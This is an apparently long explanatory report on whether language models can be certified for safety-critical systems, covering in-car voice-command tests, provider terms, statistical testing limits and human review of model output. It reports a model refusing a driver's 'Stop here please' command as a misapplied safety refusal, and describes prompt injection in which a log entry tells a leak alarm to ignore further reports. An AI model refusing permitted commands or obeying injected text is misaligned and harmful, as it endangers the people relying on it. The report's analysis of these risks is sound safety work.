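| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model stage only) | 105.07 s | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

All the delays except Gemini's mean cover the whole process. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres a second, so it would cover about 55 metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean delay and more than three kilometres during Gemini's worst. Speech recognition alone took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so the average delay would have exceeded a second even if the language model had responded instantly.

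The team gave up on a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it responded too slowly. They conclude that models that reason in writing before answering are entirely unsuitable for automotive use. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one completed run and one abandoned run of preview models. But for a steering function, a single 105-second delay is enough to refute a claim that the response time has a safe limit.

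When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models and the keyword rule chose the stop script. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Feakins and colleagues interpret this reply as a misapplied refusal of that kind. The training is meant to make chatbots safer, but refusing a command to stop is hazardous in a car.

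Speech recognition caused other errors. In the Claude run, Whisper returned empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system selected a lane change to the left. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper transcribed a remark about leaving easily after an event as a Welsh sentence, but the system still chose the expected exit script. Both cases matter for safety because the system acted without a usable instruction, and its correct choice in the second case was luck.

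The agreement figures measure how often a model matched the keyword rule, not whether its choice was correct. For "Please speed up", the rule chose a lane change to the left, and all four models matched it. The team describes the rule as a common point of comparison, not ground truth, so a model that disagrees with it may be better or dangerously wrong. Thirty commands are also too few to estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary driving, and the team set out only to show that they can happen. Because the commands were spoken live, the models also received different transcripts. Whisper's word error rate averaged 9.2% in the Gemini run and 16.7% in the GPT-5.2 run, which makes the ranking of the models unreliable.

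Their providers have since superseded all four models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. A newer model may well stop the car when asked, but the integrator would have to rerun the test to find out, because these results apply only to the versions tested.

### What the providers' own terms allow

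Under section 9 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version dated 13 November), the company's services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", and the customer is responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. Under the same terms, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify the information, must not rely "primarily or solely on the output" in decisions about a patient, and must not use the product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

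Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to decide whether outputs suit its use and where a person should review them. Customers must also tell their users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Anthropic supplies the service "as is", disclaims fitness for a particular purpose, and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. It can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice.

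Anthropic's separate usage rules add requirements for high-risk uses. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, requirements such as human oversight apply only to outputs that consumers see, so they would apparently not cover a model that drafts hazard analyses for engineers.

None of these general terms prohibits all safety-critical use, and "as is" clauses are also common in ordinary software licences. A disclaimer mainly affects who pays for a failure and is weaker evidence of how likely one is. The more serious problem for an integrator is that its safety argument may contradict the provider's stated purpose. For example, a manufacturer that sells a diagnostic device built on OpenAI's service has to justify a use that OpenAI says the service is not intended for.

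The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts also forbid customers to use reverse engineering, which is one way to fill gaps in a vendor's records.

All of this concerns access, and a large customer might negotiate better terms. A provider could also give its records to a regulator in confidence, as the FDA's master files allow. A customer who downloads a model avoids the hosting contract but may still be subject to the disclaimer. In a notice quoted by St John Lynch and colleagues, Microsoft offers healthcare models for research and development and states that they are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is".

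### Upstream and downstream safety

Providers do a great deal of safety work, but most of it does not address the integrator's question. McDermid and colleagues call the provider's work upstream safety. It examines what a model can do in general, such as help someone make a biological weapon or evade human control. Providers run benchmark tests, ask experts to attack the model, and then adjust its training or add filters.

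Downstream safety is the older engineering discipline. Engineers start with a product in its setting, identify the situations that could cause harm, and trace them to particular failures. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses when it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

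This analysis requires access to the design, which the integrator of a closed model does not have. McDermid and colleagues observe that downstream targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while evaluations have found that attempts to bypass models' safeguards succeed in tens of percent of cases. They add that nobody can tell what such a figure means for safety without knowing the context of use.

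ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a component separately from any particular car, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes certain uses, and the carmaker later checks those assumptions. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in several other combinations. Covering all of these proved harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a provider offering such an analysis would have to severely restrict the permitted uses.

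McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of work by having providers describe the general ways their models go wrong and having integrators look for the effects in their own products. Engineers already do something similar in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), where they apply prompts such as "omission", "commission" and "other than" to each function of a system.

The Talk2Drive results fit this method well. The refusal to stop is an omission, the lane change after an empty transcript is a commission, and a left turn in place of a right one is "other than". If OpenAI had published the kinds of harmless request that GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to refuse, the engineers could have examined every stop command before the first test. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. It would improve the integrator's list of hazards but would not show that the list was complete. In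 *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) likewise warn that the way general-purpose models are developed can go beyond what established, context-specific methods can handle.

### A standard for pre-trained models

Stirbu and colleagues would extend the existing SOUP procedures to these components, but St John Lynch and colleagues regard a pre-trained model as "a special kind of SOUP" that needs its own qualification standard. They found no such standard under development at the main European and international bodies, although both are working on other standards for medical AI.

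They also gave a short quiz to 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston in October 2025. Thirty per cent said they used pre-trained models in product development, and 9% did not know whether they did. When asked to classify such a model, 34% called it SOUP and 43% called it an AI component. The sample is small, and the researchers present the results as an early indication. Still, a manufacturer that does not recognise a model as SOUP might not apply the SOUP clauses to it.

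Their checklist covers the model's architecture, the source and quality of its training data, its original performance, and its behaviour on noisy or unfamiliar inputs. It also includes how well the original training suits the new task, which the ordinary SOUP clauses do not cover. They suggest publishing the checklist as a technical report, which would be guidance and not a requirement.

The strongest argument for a separate standard is that it could improve access to information about the model. An agreed list of documents would save each manufacturer from negotiating alone and let assessors compare models. But most of the information would have to come from the provider, and the Consumer Technology Association, an American trade body, has urged the FDA not to place developers of such models under its quality system rules. Even with a willing provider, a standard could not supply a trace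 from requirements to weights.

If the provider does not disclose enough, the device manufacturer remains responsible. When the source data is unavailable, St John Lynch and colleagues recommend a worst-case approach to verification and validation. The manufacturer would have to test the model on the assumption that it could have learned almost anything in training.

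## Can testing make up for not knowing how the model was built?

An integrator that cannot find out how a provider built its model can still use black-box testing, which means giving the model inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside. If the model handles thousands of inputs correctly, and they are a fair sample of those it will receive in use, it probably fails rarely, whatever its training data contained.

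Engineers have used this kind of evidence for very critical software. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The final version of the system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, with 99% confidence, of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. But the British nuclear regulator also requires "production excellence", which includes meeting the nuclear standards for hardware and software. Testing at Sizewell B was an independent check on software with a known development history, whereas an integrator of a language model wants testing to replace that history.

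### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose operators at a chemical plant type free-text log entries, and a language model raises an alarm whenever an entry reports a gas leak. Each entry that reports a leak is a demand, and a missed alarm is a failure. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of demands and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that misses one leak in ten has a 4.2% chance of passing 30 tests. Statisticians therefore rule out every value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is

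*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, ln(100), or about 4.6, replaces the 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the bound to the upper limit of each SIL:

| Level | Highest permitted failure rate per demand | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
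|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

IEC 61508 has its own table in Annex D of Part 7, an advisory annex on existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. The annex uses the strict end of each band, so its numbers are ten times higher, from 300 tests for SIL 1 to 300,000 for SIL 4. It also assumes more than 100 tests, so 30 would not be enough even for SIL 1.

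For functions that run continuously, the same formula works with hours in place of demands. Showing that a system meets the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years of running one copy. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours.

These figures assume that no test fails. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A model therefore has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the SIL 2 limit, would complete 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

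A model that raised the alarm for every log entry would pass too, so the engineers need a separate test for false alarms.

### Why testing runs out at the highest levels

Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testing one copy until it fails would take more than 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the debugging trends of six real programs to the same target, for a system that takes ten inputs a second. In each case, finding the last bug alone would take at least 45,000 years.

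They also found an exception, in which a system receives one input a month, a test takes a tenth of a second, and the expected wait falls to 16 days. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to judge every output.

The leak alarm is close to this exception. At three seconds per answer, a computer could run 30,000 tests in 25 hours, so computing time would not prevent a SIL 4 claim. The difficulty would be finding 30,000 realistic leak reports and establishing the right answer to each.

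Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours of operation without failure give an even chance of a thousand more. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours has to watch a billion first. Strong earlier evidence could shorten the wait, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. The observer would essentially have to believe before the test began that the system would meet the requirement.

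A good record on earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same reasoning gives it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. They deny having set the fixed ceiling that other authors credit to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheap computing now allows much larger simulated test campaigns. They argue that as campaigns grow, doubts about the test equipment and how correctness is judged start to matter more than the number of tests. For language models, those doubts arise even in small campaigns.

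### What prior evidence can add

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor combines test results with other evidence, stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assuming the worst about everything else. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a method that combines operating history with evidence that the software is free of faults. They say its predictions are more practical but still conservative.

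A simple version shows how much prior evidence can help. Suppose the assessor has grounds for a probability *θ* that the software has no dangerous faults at all. In the worst remaining case, its failure rate lies just above the permitted limit *b*, because such software breaks the requirement but is most likely to pass the tests. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the software breaks the requirement is at most

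(1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

At the SIL 2 limit of 1%, the number of clean tests needed to bring this probability down to 5% depends on how sure the assessor is beforehand that the software is free of faults. An assessor who starts 90% sure needs 75 tests. One who starts 50% sure needs 293, about the same as under the 3/*n* rule, and one who starts 10% sure needs 512.

There is little reason to assign a language model a high *θ*. Confidence that software has no faults normally comes from proofs, simple design and disciplined development. A model that samples its answers usually gives every token a nonzero probability, so the chance of a wrong answer is rarely zero.

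Good results from an earlier version of the model justify some prior confidence in the new one only if the assessor can show that the two are alike in the relevant ways. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software, so an integrator should expect to need at least as many tests as the 3/*n* rule requires.

### Matching the tests to real use

The bound holds only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, meaning the inputs a system receives in real use and how often each occurs. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that this is feasible for reactor protection because engineers can list the events that should trigger a shutdown (such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant), estimate how often each happens, and simulate its effects on temperature and pressure.

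Nobody can list every way an operator might report a leak. Suppose the model misses 0.1% of reports in ordinary wording and 20% of those in local shorthand. It would miss about 0.3% of all reports at a plant where 1% use shorthand, and about 4.1% at a plant where 20% do. The same version of the model would meet the SIL 2 target at the first plant but only the SIL 1 target at the second.

Real leak reports are also rare, so engineers have to invent most of the test examples. What they write at a desk may differ from what a frightened operator types during an emergency.

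Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical, not just similar, to the one behind the evidence. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never appears in the operating records but occasionally occurs in the new setting, the software's failure rate there cannot be predicted from the records. They also imagine a client with 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Each "run" of the system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its exact sequence of inputs will probably never occur again. An assistant that holds long conversations has the same problem, because everything said earlier is part of the next input.

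### Keeping the tests independent

Independence between tests is easier to achieve with a language model. The reactor system resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Engineers can similarly start each test of a language model with an empty conversation and switch off any memory of earlier ones.

They can still lose independence when they write the tests. If they turn 100 leak reports into 3,000 by asking another model to reword them, many of the new tests will share whatever made the original report hard. The 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would. Running the same report 30 times has a similar problem, because it measures how much the model's answers to that report vary but doesn't test the model on different reports.

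Daniels and Tudor object that most conventional software violates the assumptions behind the mathematics, because its probability of failure changes from one run to the next. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles leap years might run for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. They say that IEC 61508 accepts statistical techniques of this kind but DO-178C rejects them.

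Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that probability is the natural way to discuss it. The objection is also weaker for a frozen language model that handles each request afresh, because the model has no counter that could overflow, though the objection still applies to the ordinary software around the model.

### Judging the answers

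Ladkin and Littlewood require every failure to be detected, with no false reports. At Sizewell B, every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to recognise. The leak alarm's failures are also easy to recognise once people have agreed which entries report a leak.

A model that writes summaries of patients' notes is much harder to test. A person or another program has to decide whether each summary is safe, and either can be wrong. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as correct. If the checker's misses are random, a clean run limits only the failures it would have caught, and the bound becomes

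*p* < 3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)]

After 300 tests in which the checker finds no errors, the upper bound on the model's error rate is 1% if the checker catches every error, 2% if it misses half of them, and 10% if it misses 90%. If the checker never recognises some kind of error, such as a missing allergy, more tests with the same checker will not reveal it.

Checking test results also takes a lot of time. A doctor who spends five minutes on each summary needs 25 hours to judge 300 and 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to judge 30,000. Another language model could do it overnight, but it might make the same mistakes as the model under test. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes methods for finding invented facts by comparing several answers from the same model. These can expose answers that vary, but they may miss a falsehood that the model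 has learned and repeats every time.

### Changed versions and hostile inputs

Testing also needs a fixed version of the model. Daniels and Tudor say that testing must start again after any change unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. Freezing the model may not be enough, because updating the documents it uses can also change its behaviour, as Zhou notes.

Integrators can also invalidate the count before release by adjusting the prompt until the tests pass. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and runs 30 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one prompt passes all 30 is about 58%, although none is better than the others. A valid test needs a final version, inputs that nobody has used for tuning, and a team that accepts the result even if it is disappointing.

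The calculation does not hold for hostile inputs, because the bound assumes that failing inputs turn up by chance. If one input in a million suppresses the alarm, a random sample of 30,000 will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Language models are especially vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker might insert an instruction to ignore further leak reports into a log entry. The integrator needs a separate argument that attackers cannot reach the input or that such instructions have no effect.

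### Two statistical proposals from 2026

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence that AI is safe without saying what failure rate would be acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate to fill this gap. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate whether the system meets the limit.

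RoMA takes an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the model's confidence in a wrong answer would cross the danger threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

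The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it does need confidence scores, which a hosted service may not supply. It also requires those scores to be normally distributed. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the test for normality when the altered copies contain typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be good. In one comparison, RoMA gave 94.44% where an exact count gave 94.61%. But that 0.17-point difference is larger than the entire failure allowance at SIL 3.

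Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but report no measurements from it. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error. Under this method, estimating an average to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take about 73 years at a billion images a second.

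Even a successful certificate would omit important failures. RoMA starts from inputs that the model already gets right, so the score does not count the model's errors on unaltered inputs. The certificate also excludes hostile inputs and conditions outside the agreed range, and a material update requires a new certificate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (July 2026) took a different approach in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, using the model's internal workings. They treat all possible answers to one fixed prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. Their program searches for harmful branches, guided by patterns in the model's internal activity, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Any harmful branches it misses could only increase the total, so the sum is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer,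 if the judge of harm is correct.

A safety claim needs an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues calculate theirs from ordinary sampling, and in their tests on small open models it ranged from about 4% to 28%. For one prompt, the true value could lie anywhere between the lower bound of about 4 in 10 million and the upper bound of about 5%. More samples would reduce the upper bound, but only at the rate given by the 3/*n* rule.

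The lower bound can still disprove an exaggerated claim, such as a provider's claim that harmful answers to this prompt occur less than once in a billion times. But all the results apply to single prompts, whereas the leak alarm needs a figure for every report the operators might write. The researchers leave the extension to a whole distribution of prompts for future work.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

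A benchmark score is the share of a standard set of questions that a model answers correctly, so a score of 98% means a 2% failure rate on that set alone. Benchmark designers choose questions for purposes such as separating strong models from weak ones, and the mix is unlikely to match what a particular plant or hospital will send the model. The failure rate there could be higher or lower.

Benchmarks also tend to count all errors equally, whereas a SIL limits dangerous failures. A model that sometimes misspells a valve number and one that sometimes misses a leak could get the same score.

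Benchmark scores can also be fragile. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. They say this "definitively proves" that certification by benchmark can pass unsafe systems. The finding does show that a model's response to one wording is weak evidence of how it will respond to others, though the size of the effect will vary with the model and the task.

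Benchmarks help an integrator reject obviously weak models and choose which ones to test. To support a claim about failure rate, the integrator needs its own sample of inputs and its own definition of a dangerous answer.

### Which integrity levels could testing alone support?

Testing is most likely to make up for not knowing how the model was built when the task is narrow and has few permitted outputs, like the leak alarm. The integrator would run a frozen copy on its own hardware, carry nothing over between requests, keep attackers away from the input and draw the tests from real past cases. Testing could then plausibly show that the model meets the SIL 1 failure limit, because it is practical to run the 300 failure-free tests specified in the IEC 61508 annex, and moderate errors in the operational profile are acceptable at SIL 1.

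SIL 2 is a borderline case. Running 300 to 3,000 tests without a failure is feasible, but one overlooked kind of report that makes up 1% of demands and always fails would use up the whole allowance for failures. Ladkin and Littlewood see "significant obstacles" to relying on statistical testing alone from SIL 2 upwards. A claim at this level would be credible only with a large set of real demands and strong evidence that future demands will resemble them.

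An overlooked kind of report could invalidate a SIL 3 claim even if it made up only one demand in 1,000, and a SIL 4 claim at one in 10,000. No integrator is likely to know the operational profile of free text that precisely, so testing alone cannot support either level, even though a computer could run the tests in days. For a model that writes free text, the integrator would need a measured miss rate for the checker before claiming even SIL 1.

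Even a successful claim would cover only the failure rate, and not the development requirements that come with every SIL.

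## Does checking by a qualified person make certifying the model unnecessary?

An integrator that can neither obtain a model's development records nor test the model enough to do without them can have a qualified person check each output before anyone uses it. This approach, called human-led verification, relies on the person's checks instead of evidence about the model. Companies similarly let a new graduate draft a test plan on her first day because a senior engineer will review it and take responsibility for the result.

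If checking by a qualified person works for language models, the integrator has to defend only the checked output, so the models' undisclosed training data and lack of a specification matter much less.

### The argument from existing practice

Siyuan Ji of Loughborough University argues in *AI as Consumer and Participant* that checking by a qualified person makes certifying the model unnecessary, and calls the worry about language models in regulated industries a "category confusion". In Ji's proposal, the model helps engineers write and query the engineering record but is not part of the certified product. A named person makes every statement that enters the record. The record shows which content a model proposed, and a proposal becomes authoritative only after a defined review. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who already have it.

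Ji also expects the certification evidence to improve, because certifiers would get a fuller and earlier record of the reasons for design decisions. Engineers often reconstruct these reasons long afterwards, when a certification review is due. Ji would have them record each reason when they make the decision, along with its source and how well established it is, because the model needs this information to give answers based on the project.

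Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, support a more cautious version. They find that language models can bring substantial benefits as engineering support tools, but that without safeguards they are a significant source of development risk. They warn against rejecting the tools without good reason as well as relying on them too much. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, also recommend careful human oversight, along with validation practices and training for engineers, but say that researchers still need to find out how well these measures work in practice.

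The most familiar precedent is the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official force, states that typical safety-critical aerospace projects use many unqualified tools, including the compiler. Projects can use an unqualified compiler because they test the software it produces.

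### What the tool qualification rules require

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. The FAA accepts this section and its companion standard, DO-330, as a way to qualify tools. If a model drafts code and engineers carry out every review and test that DO-178C requires, the model needs no qualification, even for Level A software.

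Where the exemption does not apply, the required rigour depends on what the tool could do wrong. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, an analysis of the standard for the FAA, set out its three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify skipping some other activity.
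3. The tool could miss an error, but engineers use its result only for the check it performs.

A code generator meets the first criterion and needs Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1) for Level A software but only TQL-4 for Level D. A program that checks code against a style standard meets the third criterion and needs only TQL-5. TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14.

The exemption saves less work when the model does the checking. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the independent verification must then confirm the activity that the tool replaced. If a model examines 500 requirements and reports no contradictions, somebody has to search all 500 again, because reading the report and finding it sensible does not verify it.

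The integrator could try to qualify such a model at TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool, so the provider's missing records would not be an obstacle. But as Holloway and Graydon show, the user still has to define the tool's operational requirements in sufficient detail, show that the installed tool meets them, control its configuration and assess its known problems. A general-purpose model already has trouble meeting similar conditions as off-the-shelf software.

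The standards for cars and industrial plant sort tools differently, but both give some credit for catching a tool's errors:

| Standard | How it sorts tools | What catching the errors changes |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, section 12.2 | By whether the tool could insert an error or only miss one, and by software level | A tool needs no qualification if people verify its output independently |
| ISO 26262, Part 8, clause 11 | By whether a tool malfunction could affect safety, and how likely the process is to prevent or detect the resulting error | High confidence in detection puts the tool in the lowest class, which needs no qualification |
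| IEC 61508, Part 3, clause 7.4.4 | T1 tools cannot affect the executable code, T2 tools can miss faults in it, and T3 tools can introduce faults | If a T3 tool lacks evidence that it meets its specification, other measures must control the faults it could cause |

Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, says that as a rule of thumb under both DO-178C and ISO 26262, a project needs evidence about a tool that replaces a manual process if nobody manually reviews the tool's output.

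These rules support Ji's argument only if the check is good enough. Under ISO 26262, an integrator that relies on reviewers to avoid qualification must have good reason to be highly confident that they will detect the model's errors. Measuring how often the reviewers miss errors could justify that confidence, but their job titles do not.

### The compiler is a weaker precedent than it seems

Engineers normally verify a compiler by running the compiled program and comparing its behaviour with the requirements, rather than by reading the compiler's output line by line. If the program opens a valve that it should close, the test fails, even if the code looks professional.

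"Verification" is also a technical term in aviation. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the aviation consultancy AFuzion, points out that checking a tool's output has to follow the verification process in section 6 of DO-178C. That process includes planned reviews, analyses and tests, so skimming a draft and pressing "accept" would not qualify.

The process also gives engineers several chances to catch the same error. A faulty line of code might get past a reviewer and still fail a test. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes these "multiple verification filters" as one of the main principles of DO-178C. The standard therefore sets stricter requirements for a tool when engineers use its result to skip another of these checks on Level A or B software.

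Similarly, a team developing airborne hardware may test an early description of a chip, then repeat enough of the tests on a more detailed simulation or on the hardware itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* explains that the team then needs no tool qualification, because the later tests independently assess the earlier results. The team still has to compare the results and trace them to the requirements.

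Existing practice is therefore good support for letting a model draft code that will go through the full process, but much weaker support for letting it draft a document that one expert reads once.

A hazard analysis is often such a document, and some tool rules barely cover it. DO-178C starts from the results of the aircraft's safety assessment, so its tool rules do not cover a model that helps with that assessment. IEC 61508 assigns tools for writing requirements to class T1, which has the lightest obligations, if they cannot generate code. A model that drafts hazard lists would probably fall into the same class, despite the harm an omitted hazard can cause.

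### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

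These duties have not yet taken effect. Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because separate EU product laws govern them, and a model that only drafts engineering documents might not count as high-risk.

The Act also does not let human oversight replace evidence about the system. A high-risk system must meet further requirements for risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness.

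### Plausible text and untested supervisors

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, doubt that people can simply move from writing safety arguments to supervising a model that writes them. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they reviewed 14 works that proposed such uses and found that only eight described a study of whether the method worked.

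Some of those studies tested a model on the notation for safety arguments, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce examples that people had written. One team asked for possible objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that the model completely identified more than half of the objections on the team's list. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so that data may have included them. The examples were also tiny compared with the argument for a real aircraft. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any domain.

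They also argue that a language model produces text without regard for whether it is true. In one example, Google's AI overview answered a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The overview gave a reasonable-looking list of steps for building a safety case, but took PES to mean personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. Any safety engineer would spot that mistake, but a wrong assumption about a sensor could be stated just as confidently and be much harder to notice.

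Graydon and Lehman accept that human authors make mistakes too, but argue that supervising a model is a different task from writing and that nobody knows how well people do it. A fair trial would compare the whole process, including the people, with alternatives such as ordinary drafting by people and cheap aids like a checklist of common flaws in safety arguments.

Language models have also improved since the review appeared in May 2025. They may well make fewer errors now, but that would not show how well the supervisors perform.

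Parasoft, a company that sells software testing tools, responds to the NASA report by recommending that engineers restrict a model's drafts to verifiable sources. A reviewer can then check a statement such as "all 212 braking tests passed" by opening the test log. This helps less if the tests did not cover wet roads, because the conclusion drawn from the logs could be wrong even if every cited log is genuine.

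### If an expert has to check everything, what has the model saved?

Many organisations turn to generative models to reduce their dependence on a few experts. *Can we digitally engineer expertise for the masses?*, an essay from the high-assurance software company Galois, argues that requiring a person to interpret the output "defeats the purpose". The organisation still needs the same experts, and the bottleneck moves from writing to checking because they now have to review, filter and supplement a large volume of generated material.

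The essay apparently dates from around 2023, and its doubts about model performance may be out of date. The argument about experts still holds wherever every output needs a full review. But its force depends on what the organisation wanted. A company that hoped to work without experts has gained little, while one that wants its experts to produce more may still benefit. The time saved on one task is roughly

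*t*_write − *t*_check − *q* × *t*_fix

where *t*_write is the time an expert needs to do the work unaided, *t*_check is the time needed to check a draft properly, *q* is the share of drafts that need repair and *t*_fix is the average repair time.

Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a test script and one hour to check a drafted one, and a quarter of the drafts need two hours of repair. The model then saves an average of two and a half hours per script. But if a hazard analysis takes 40 hours, and engineers can find what a draft omitted only by doing the full analysis themselves, the model saves no time. It may still improve the result by suggesting something the engineers missed.

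Managers may count the saving before anyone has measured *t*_check. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI in safety engineering, reports that some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. When managers see a draft appear in minutes, they may shorten the whole schedule. The saving could then come from cutting the check that was supposed to make the model acceptable.

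### The value of doing the analysis

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, University of York lecturer Alexander (2026) argues that hazard analysis is valuable mainly because it teaches engineers things they did not know about their system. The hazard list or fault tree is a by-product, and its numbers may be questionable. Even if checking took little effort, nobody could tell from the document alone how much the engineers had learned.

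A team might spend a morning arguing about why a pump could restart by itself and discover that two controllers restore power in a different order after a blackout. The final hazard list would contain only the line "unexpected pump restart", which a language model might have produced in seconds. But the team would also know about the controllers and remember them when someone proposes a design change the next year.

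A defender of human-led verification could correctly point out that assessors already judge hazard analyses largely from documents, and that people can fill in a form without thinking. But when people write an analysis, an assessor can ask them what they considered and rejected. If a model wrote it and the engineers only approved it, they may have no answer.

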